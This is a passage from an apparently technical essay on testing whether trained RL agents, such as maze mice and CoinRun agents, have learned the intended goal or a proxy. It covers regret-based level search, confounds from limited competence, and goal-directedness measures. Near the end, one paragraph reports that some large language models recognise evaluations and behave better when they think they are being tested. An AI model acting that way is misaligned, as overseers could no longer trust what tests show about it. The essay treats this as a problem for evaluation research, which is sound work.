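- ACCEL does the same, but also makes small random edits to stored levels to produce similar ones.

Mice trained with domain randomisation pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods produced cheese-seeking mice at 1%, and some did so at lower percentages. The most powerful combination, ACCEL with exact knowledge of the best possible return, worked in all three mazes even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was distinguishing. At 0%, an adversary has no distinguishing levels to repeat, and in the main experiments ACCEL's edits couldn't create any. A version whose edits could create them prevented goal misgeneralization at 0%.

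Outside small mazes, nobody knows the best possible return exactly, so the practical version of the search estimates regret as the highest return the agent has ever had in that level minus its recent average. If a mouse never reaches the cheese in a level, both numbers are 0, so its estimated regret is 0 even if the cheese was easy to reach. In Keys and Chests, where a mouse rarely scores high by luck in distinguishing levels, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation. Researchers are still working on better estimates, for instance in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

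### Using the search for diagnosis

A tester diagnosing a finished agent would keep its policy fixed and vary only the levels. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that does this in a simulated football game. MADRID searches for levels where one of several reference policies does better than the fixed policy, so it doesn't rely on the agent's own best score. It sorts these levels by their features and by which reference policy did better, so the tester sees different weaknesses instead of many examples of the same one. In CoinRun, an agent trained with coins in random places could serve as the reference policy.

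In *COvolve* (2026), a language model proposes changes to an environment, and the system keeps the version where the current policies get the lowest return. This is convenient for generating varied levels, but if the agent can't reach the goal, a level can have low return without high regret. A tester who adapted this method would have to discard such levels.

None of these searches identifies a proxy goal, so the tester still has to compare the agent's behavior with a list of candidates. The methods could work well together. Images from high-regret levels would give DivDis or ACE the conflicts they need to produce candidates, and greedy selection could then choose levels that distinguish those candidates.

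Regret-based search also requires the correct reward in every level it finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this, but note that reward functions may be wrong in unusual situations. Suppose a programming error leaves the reward in the corner when the cheese moves. The search will then flag a mouse that correctly goes to the cheese, because its regret is high, and miss one that goes to the corner, because it has no regret. ACE avoids this problem in CoinRun by using no rewards from the new levels and asking a person to choose between the candidates.

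### When a test becomes training

Training an agent on the levels where it failed may correct its goal, but those levels can then no longer show whether it did. Suppose a tester moves the cheese to various places in the left half of the maze and trains the mouse until it always reaches the cheese. The mouse may have learned to seek cheese anywhere, or to seek it only on the left and otherwise go to the corner. Both goals earn full reward in these mazes, so success there doesn't show which one it learned.

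Using new levels of the same kind only partly solves the problem. Armstrong and colleagues tested their retrained agent on new levels, but its reward function came from images of moved coins, and it had already practised in levels with moved coins. Its higher score is good evidence that it had learned to collect more coins in levels like these, but weaker evidence about what it would do after some other change, such as starting in the middle of the level with the coin to its left. The same test revealed more about the original agent, which had never encountered a moved coin.

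Kleine Buening and colleagues tested in separate environments from those where they watched the expert. *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (2026) retrains agents on generated environments and likewise measures improvement on separate ones. A tester diagnosing goals should also hold back whole kinds of change from the search. For example, if the search moves the cheese, the final test could also change its colour or add a second piece.

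Using a test to select agents can make it less informative, even if no agent trains on it. Suppose a team trains 20 agents that each choose at random between the cheese and the corner, and it keeps any agent that picks the cheese in all five test mazes. Each agent has a 1 in 32 chance of passing, so there is a 47% chance that at least one will. The team would need new mazes to find out whether an agent that passed really prefers cheese.

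A tester also can't use levels chosen by a search to estimate how often an agent fails on ordinary levels. An agent might miss the cheese in 90 of the 100 levels with the highest regret but in only 1% of ordinary ones. The tester needs a separate random sample of ordinary levels to estimate the failure rate on them.

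## How the agent's competence limits the diagnosis

A mouse that misses the cheese may not want it, or may want it but be unable to reach it. The calculations so far mostly assume that an agent reaches the object it pursues, apart from occasional mistakes. Each run of a less competent agent gives less evidence about its goal, and if the agent is worse at reaching one object than another, its results can suggest the wrong goal.

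### How many runs a clumsy agent needs

Suppose an agent's goal is either A or B, and a tester considers the two equally likely. In each run, the agent reaches the object it wants with probability p and otherwise reaches the other one. Every run that ends at A multiplies the odds in favour of A by p/(1 − p), and every run that ends at B divides them by the same number. If the agent wants A, the logarithm of the odds therefore rises in each run by an average of

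(2p − 1) ln(p/(1 − p))

To reach odds of 100 to 1, these gains have to add up to ln 100, or about 4.6.

| p | Average gain per run | Runs needed for 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.76 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 57 |
| 0.55 | 0.02 | 230 |

These are averages, so some diagnoses will need more runs. When p is close to 0.5, halving the agent's advantage over chance roughly quadruples the average number of runs needed.

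The maze agents that had to choose between colour and shape stepped on the unwanted object first in about 20% of levels. At that rate, about six runs would usually be enough to tell which of the two goals an agent had learned. Runs in which the agent reaches neither object give no evidence about its goal, provided they are equally common under both goals. If 85% of runs end that way, the tester needs about 37 runs instead of six.

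The tester also has to estimate p, and overestimating it makes weak evidence look strong. Suppose the agent reaches A in 6 runs out of 10, two more than B. The odds in favour of A are then (p/(1 − p))², which is 81 to 1 if p is 0.9 but only 2.25 to 1 if p is 0.6. This result also suggests that 0.9 is too high, because an agent with p = 0.9 would reach its goal in 6 or fewer runs out of 10 only about 1% of the time. It's safer to measure competence separately, for example by counting the steps the agent takes to reach an object when there is only one.

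### When more runs make the answer worse

Now suppose the agent wants A but can reach it in only 30 of 100 levels, perhaps because the others require a difficult jump, and it goes to B in the remaining 70. A tester who assumes that the agent reaches its preferred object 80% of the time, whether that object is A or B, will calculate odds of about 10²⁴ to 1 that it wants B. That conclusion is wrong, and testing another hundred levels would only make the tester more certain of it.

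The remedy is to test each object alone. The tester runs every level three times, once with only A, once with only B and once with both. If the agent can reach B everywhere, three possible agents would produce these results:

| What the agent wants | Only A present | Only B present | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with B as second choice | A in 30 levels | B in 100 | A in 30, B in 70 |
| B, with A as second choice | A in 30 levels | B in 100 | B in 100 |
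| Both equally | A in 30 levels | B in 100 | A in 15, B in 85 |

The runs with a single object give the same results for all three agents, but they identify the 30 levels in which the agent has a real choice. In those levels, the agent that prefers A chooses it 30 times, the one that prefers B never chooses it, and the indifferent one chooses it about 15 times.

This works only if the agent wants both objects to some degree. An agent that wants only B may ignore A even when A is the only object present, and the tester could mistake its indifference for inability. The preference also applies only to the levels the agent can complete, which may be the ones where A is nearby.

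Testing each object alone can also reveal that the agent has trouble seeing one of them, which biases the results in the same way as poor jumping. For example, the lines disappeared when the maze agent's input image was shrunk.

### The chasm and the follower

The XLand agent trained by Stooke and colleagues failed two hand-written tasks that illustrate how little a failure can reveal. One involved a chasm, and in the other, a co-player followed the agent, which had to lead it to a particular floor.

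An agent whose target is on the far side of a chasm will stay on the near side if it can't cross, and so will an agent with no goal on the far side. The score doesn't distinguish them either, because XLand gives a reward only while the whole goal is true, and a failed attempt earns the same zero as no attempt. A tester could build a bridge over the chasm and run the task again. If the agent then goes straight across to the target, it probably failed the first time because it didn't know how to cross.

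The follower task requires more of the agent. It has to understand a goal about another player's position, notice that the player is following it, and work out that it can bring the player to the correct floor by going there. The agent could have failed at any of these steps. To test the first step separately, the tester could start both players on the correct floor, so that the agent only has to stay there. If it leaves and the follower goes with it, it may have misread the description.

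Further training is another way to measure ability. Stooke and colleagues found that 100 million extra steps on a new task, about 30 minutes of computing, could greatly raise the agent's score, while an agent trained on that task from scratch often failed completely. But *Goal Misgeneralization* provisionally defines ability in a way that allows only a little further tuning, and 100 million steps is half of the CoinRun agent's entire training. The extra training may also change the agent's goal, so the tester should train a copy and treat the copy's success as evidence only that the original was close to having the ability.

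### Scoring the agent on the proxy goal

When the alternative goal is a corner, a tester can't offer the cheese alone, because every maze has corners. Besides using the corner score described earlier, Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked their mice's competence by scoring how well they reached the cheese when it was in the corner. Both goals lead to the same place in those levels, so a capable mouse should do well whichever one it has.

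The mice did well there after every kind of training, in both this maze and the one with the dish. The exception was Keys and Chests, where agents trained only with many keys and few chests did worse when keys were scarce, a situation they had never met. Lack of practice is a simpler explanation for that low score than a wrong goal, but a tester who saw only the score might suspect the goal.

In levels where the goals conflict, the cheese and corner scores together suggest what went wrong:

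| Cheese score | Corner score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The mouse seeks the cheese |
| Low | High | The mouse seeks the corner |
| High | High | The mouse visits the corner and then the cheese |
| Low | Low | The mouse can't navigate here, or it has some other goal |

A high corner score rules out general incompetence, but it doesn't prove that the mouse could have reached the cheese. If the cheese was almost always in the corner during training, the mouse has had little practice at getting anywhere else. It might want the cheese but be unable to plan a route to the middle of the maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained mice entirely on levels with the cheese in random places, which at least gave them a realistic maximum score, since some of the test levels were impossible.

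Average scores can also hide failures in particular places. In another experiment, the researchers made 122 versions of one maze by moving only the cheese, keeping the walls and the starting square the same. Some mice that found the cheese almost everywhere had blind spots, positions where they regularly missed it. Watching where the mouse goes when it misses the cheese would help to explain a blind spot. Running to the corner suggests that the proxy still has some influence, whereas getting stuck halfway suggests a navigation problem.

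### Does the path have a goal at all?

When both scores are low, the tester must determine whether the agent is pursuing a third goal or none. Langosco and colleagues do this with an agents-and-devices comparison, which tests whether the observed path is more probable if the agent is pursuing a goal (p_agt) or following a fixed rule without one (p_dev).

They calculated both probabilities on a 20 × 20 grid. On the agent side, every accessible square is a possible goal with equal weight. The model moves towards its goal but makes a random move with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so it allows for any degree of clumsiness. A device is a table that assigns a move to each kind of square the device might be facing (empty, wall, start or goal), with the same allowance for random moves. A smaller number in the middle columns means a more probable path:

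| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the target in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the target used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders, then follows a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The comparison gives the right answer each time, though the capability failure is by far the closest case, with odds of about 14 to 1 against an agent. However, these paths came from scripts the researchers wrote, not from trained networks. In the scripted failure, the agent moved at random for 50 steps unless it happened to cross the memorised route. Random wandering is easy to recognise as aimless, but real agents often fail by getting stuck, and an agent that walks straight into a dead end and stays there looks much like one whose goal is the dead end.

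The verdict also depends on which goals and devices the tester allows. On this grid, "always move right" is a device. In a quarter of all the tables, the agent moves right when the square ahead is empty, while any single goal square has a weight of about 1 in 400, so a policy that runs straight to the right-hand edge would probably count as a device. Under the formal definition, it then wouldn't be a case of goal misgeneralization, even though "press right whenever possible" is one of the remaining explanations of the CoinRun agent, the best-known example. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing sensible starting weights for the possible goals is generally hard.

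*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a score. This score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, is based on how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming it has a certain goal than by assuming it acts at random.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, and it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The model of a cheese-seeking mouse chooses each action with a probability proportional to

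exp(β × expected value of the action)

where β stands for competence. At β = 0 the model chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. The value that best predicts this mouse is β = ln 2, which makes the model move towards the cheese 80% of the time too. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same average for random guessing:

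(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. It would therefore take about 24 choices to reach odds of 100 to 1 that the 80% mouse is seeking the cheese rather than moving at random, compared with 7 for the perfect mouse. It takes only 6 runs to tell whether the 80% mouse is seeking the cheese or a rival goal at the other end. A tester can therefore have too little evidence to be sure that a clumsy agent has a goal, but enough to tell which of two goals it has, assuming it has one.

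They tested the measure on a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. As they made the agent choose more of its moves at random, its score fell towards zero, although its underlying goal stayed the same. A low score can therefore reflect a lack of skill. It can also mean that the agent is pursuing something that isn't among the variables in the calculation. A high score can be misleading too if those variables include the agent's own actions. Any policy without randomness then gets the maximum score, because we can always describe the agent as wanting to do exactly what it does.

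Another experiment on the same grid enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, which made the goal easier to reach. The agent's score for the true goal fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying. But when the program searched for whichever goal best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so it looked as if it wanted only those. Starting the agent from the other side of the target would correct this impression.

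A tester can account for skill by comparing the agent's score with how well it does in levels where all the candidate goals agree. Suppose a mouse scores 0.19 for cheese. If it goes the wrong way 20% of the time whatever it is looking for, then 0.19 is as high as it can score, and it may want nothing but cheese. If it never goes wrong in the levels where the goals agree, it probably leaves the cheese behind for some reason other than lack of skill.

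### Wrong goal or bad planning?

We need some idea of an agent's goal to judge which of its moves are mistakes, but we can't infer that goal from its moves without some idea of which ones are mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine both.

They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The observed policy π satisfies π = p(R). If a mouse runs past the cheese to the corner in every maze, at least three combinations fit:

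| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Reach the corner | Takes the shortest path to the goal |
| Reach the cheese | Goes to the corner whatever the goal is |
| Avoid the corner | Does the opposite of what the goal requires |

Their theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy. Watching the mouse in more mazes doesn't help, since the planner can ignore the goal in those as well. This ambiguity is worse than the two that Amin and Singh described, because one of those is harmless and observing the agent in enough environments can remove the other.

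Preferring simpler explanations may not favour the first one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Any pair of planner and goal that explains the policy can be run to produce it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A planner that just outputs the policy, paired with a reward of zero everywhere, needs hardly any extra code, so it is among the simplest pairs. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the last row of the table, adds little more than two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. This last claim is a conjecture about humans, whose judgement goes wrong in many specific ways, and the arguments for it are mostly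 qualitative.

The conjecture is much less convincing for a mouse in a maze. The shortest program that produces its behaviour in ten thousand mazes is probably something like "take the shortest path to the corner", which is a sensible planner with a sensible goal. A planner that ignores its goal would need the same program plus an extra instruction. Even for humans, the shortest available explanation can be both reasonable and very complicated. Similar reasoning would also count against physics. The law "the whole of history now happens", applied to an empty universe, accounts for every observation, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

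That still leaves the reversed pair, which is almost exactly as simple as the sensible one. Choosing between them doesn't matter for predicting behaviour, because a mouse that wants to avoid the corner and always does the opposite of what it wants will go to the corner every time. It matters to Armstrong and Mindermann because they want machines to satisfy human preferences, and a machine that inferred the reversed pair would try to give people the opposite of what they want.

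Whether an agent has the wrong goal or lacks skill can also matter to someone who plans to train it further. Practice at navigation might help a mouse that wants the cheese but looks in the wrong place find it more often, but it would make a mouse that wants the corner better at reaching the corner.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the missing information has to come from assumptions about what counts as reasonable planning. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make as few of these assumptions as possible. They assumed that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks, so its planner can't change arbitrarily from one maze to the next. Since this doesn't exclude the reversed pair, they also either assumed that the agent is close to optimal or used a set of tasks in which they already knew its goal.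 They then trained a neural network to imitate the planners of simulated agents with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness.

Learning the planner could lead to better guesses about the goal than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was a less accurate planner than an exact calculation, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning.

Unlike students of human behaviour, testers of trained agents can measure how well an agent plans without knowing which of the candidate goals it has. They can do this in levels where all those goals require the same behaviour. To apply the measurement to levels where the goals conflict, they must assume that the agent plans equally well in both kinds of level. This is reasonable if only the cheese has moved. It's much less safe if the new levels also look different, because a change of contrast is enough to make a CoinRun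 agent play badly.

### When the model of behaviour is wrong

Any such assumption will be at least slightly wrong. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked how wrong it can be before the inferred reward function is no longer close enough to the true one. They used two standards for "close enough": having the same optimal policies, and ranking all policies in the same order.

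They found that the model in which agents always act optimally is highly sensitive to error. A model in which better actions are just more probable, as in the calculation for the 80% mouse, tolerates at least moderate error. A third common model, in which agents maximise reward while staying as unpredictable as possible, falls between the two.

The earlier examples illustrate which errors are tolerable. When the agent reached A in 6 runs out of 10, a wrong value of p changed the tester's confidence but not the conclusion, because A was still the more likely goal. The tester reached the opposite of the correct conclusion when the agent could reach A in only 30% of levels, because the error in the tester's model favoured one object over the other.

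None of the three models is reliable if its discount factor is wrong. In the test for how much an agent values shields, the agent chooses a shield over an apple when the shield is five steps nearer but not when it is four steps nearer. With a discount factor of 0.9, these choices imply that a shield is worth between 0.59 and 0.66 apples. If the agent's actual discount factor is 0.99, they imply that a shield is worth between 0.95 and 0.96 apples. Assuming 0.9 would therefore make an agent that values shields almost as much as apples look only mildly attracted to them.

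The models are equally sensitive to errors about how actions change the world. If a tester wrongly believes that a mouse can squeeze through a gap, the mouse's long detour past the dish will look like a preference for the dish.

Skalse notes that a complete model of how human preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science, so some error is unavoidable. A neural network is easier to study, because a tester can put it in the same position a thousand times and count its choices. The tester also knows the discount factor used in training, but the network may not act as if it had that factor. It's better to estimate the discount factor from the network's choices between near and distant copies of the same object. If the network has learned to value size, the tester can instead offer a small object nearby and a large one further away.

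### What a capable agent can hide

In the formula for clumsy agents, the evidence from each run grows without limit as p approaches 1, so a single run by a nearly perfect agent can be almost decisive. Yet good planning can also hide an agent's goal. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a hole and two rewards of different sizes. The rational choice is to move away from the hole whichever reward is larger. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference. A tester with a competent agent should remove the hole, since any danger serious enough to determine the route will hide the agent's other preferences.

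Capable agents may also avoid having to choose between goals. Suppose the corner is 8 steps to the left of a mouse, the cheese is 10 steps to the right, and the episode lasts 30 steps even if the mouse reaches one of them sooner. A clumsy mouse that needs two moves per step of progress has time to reach only one. A skilled mouse can visit the corner and then the cheese in 26 moves, and its final score will be the same under either goal. A level that forced a choice early in training may therefore no longer force one as the agent improves. The tester can shorten the episode or end it when the mouse reaches the first object.

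Different goals can also require the same early steps, and a capable agent is more likely to have learned those steps. Stooke and colleagues noticed that their XLand agent sought out another player to see what it was doing, whatever the agent's own goal was. The agent also used its gadget to remove a player holding an object relevant to its goal, regardless of what that player intended. A tester who saw only these episodes might conclude that the agent's goal was to be near other players or to remove rivals.

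MacDermott and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let D be the agent's decisions, T the thing it ultimately cares about, and S a set of intermediate conditions. If D can tell us nothing more about T once we know S, then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D)

where MEG is their goal-directedness score. Suppose a mouse's moves affect whether it gets the cheese only through which room it ends up in. The mouse will then appear at least as strongly directed towards the room as towards the cheese. So a high score for the room doesn't show that the mouse wants to be there for its own sake. Moving the cheese to another room would separate the two goals, because the mouse's choice of room would then have to depend on where the cheese is.

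The theorem also implies that an agent with a distant goal has to act on the nearer conditions that lead to it, so a tester can find signs that it has a goal without waiting for the end. The tester may still have to wait until the plans for different goals diverge to identify which goal the agent has.

A sufficiently capable agent might also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Recent large language models can already often distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use, sometimes stating in their written reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. Researchers have found that some models behave better when they classify a scenario as a test. Good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem.

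The maze and CoinRun agents had no reason to learn to behave differently when tested, since nothing in their training rewarded it. But a test can affect an agent's behaviour even if the agent has no concept of a test. If mazes with two objects occur only in tests, a network may respond to the second object in a way unrelated to its usual goal, and the tester would then measure a preference that never operates in ordinary mazes. To check for this, the tester could add a second object to ordinary levels without creating a conflict, for instance by placing it behind a wall where the agent can see it but not reach it. If the agent's route to the first object changes, the second object is affecting its behaviour in some way other than by offering it a choice.
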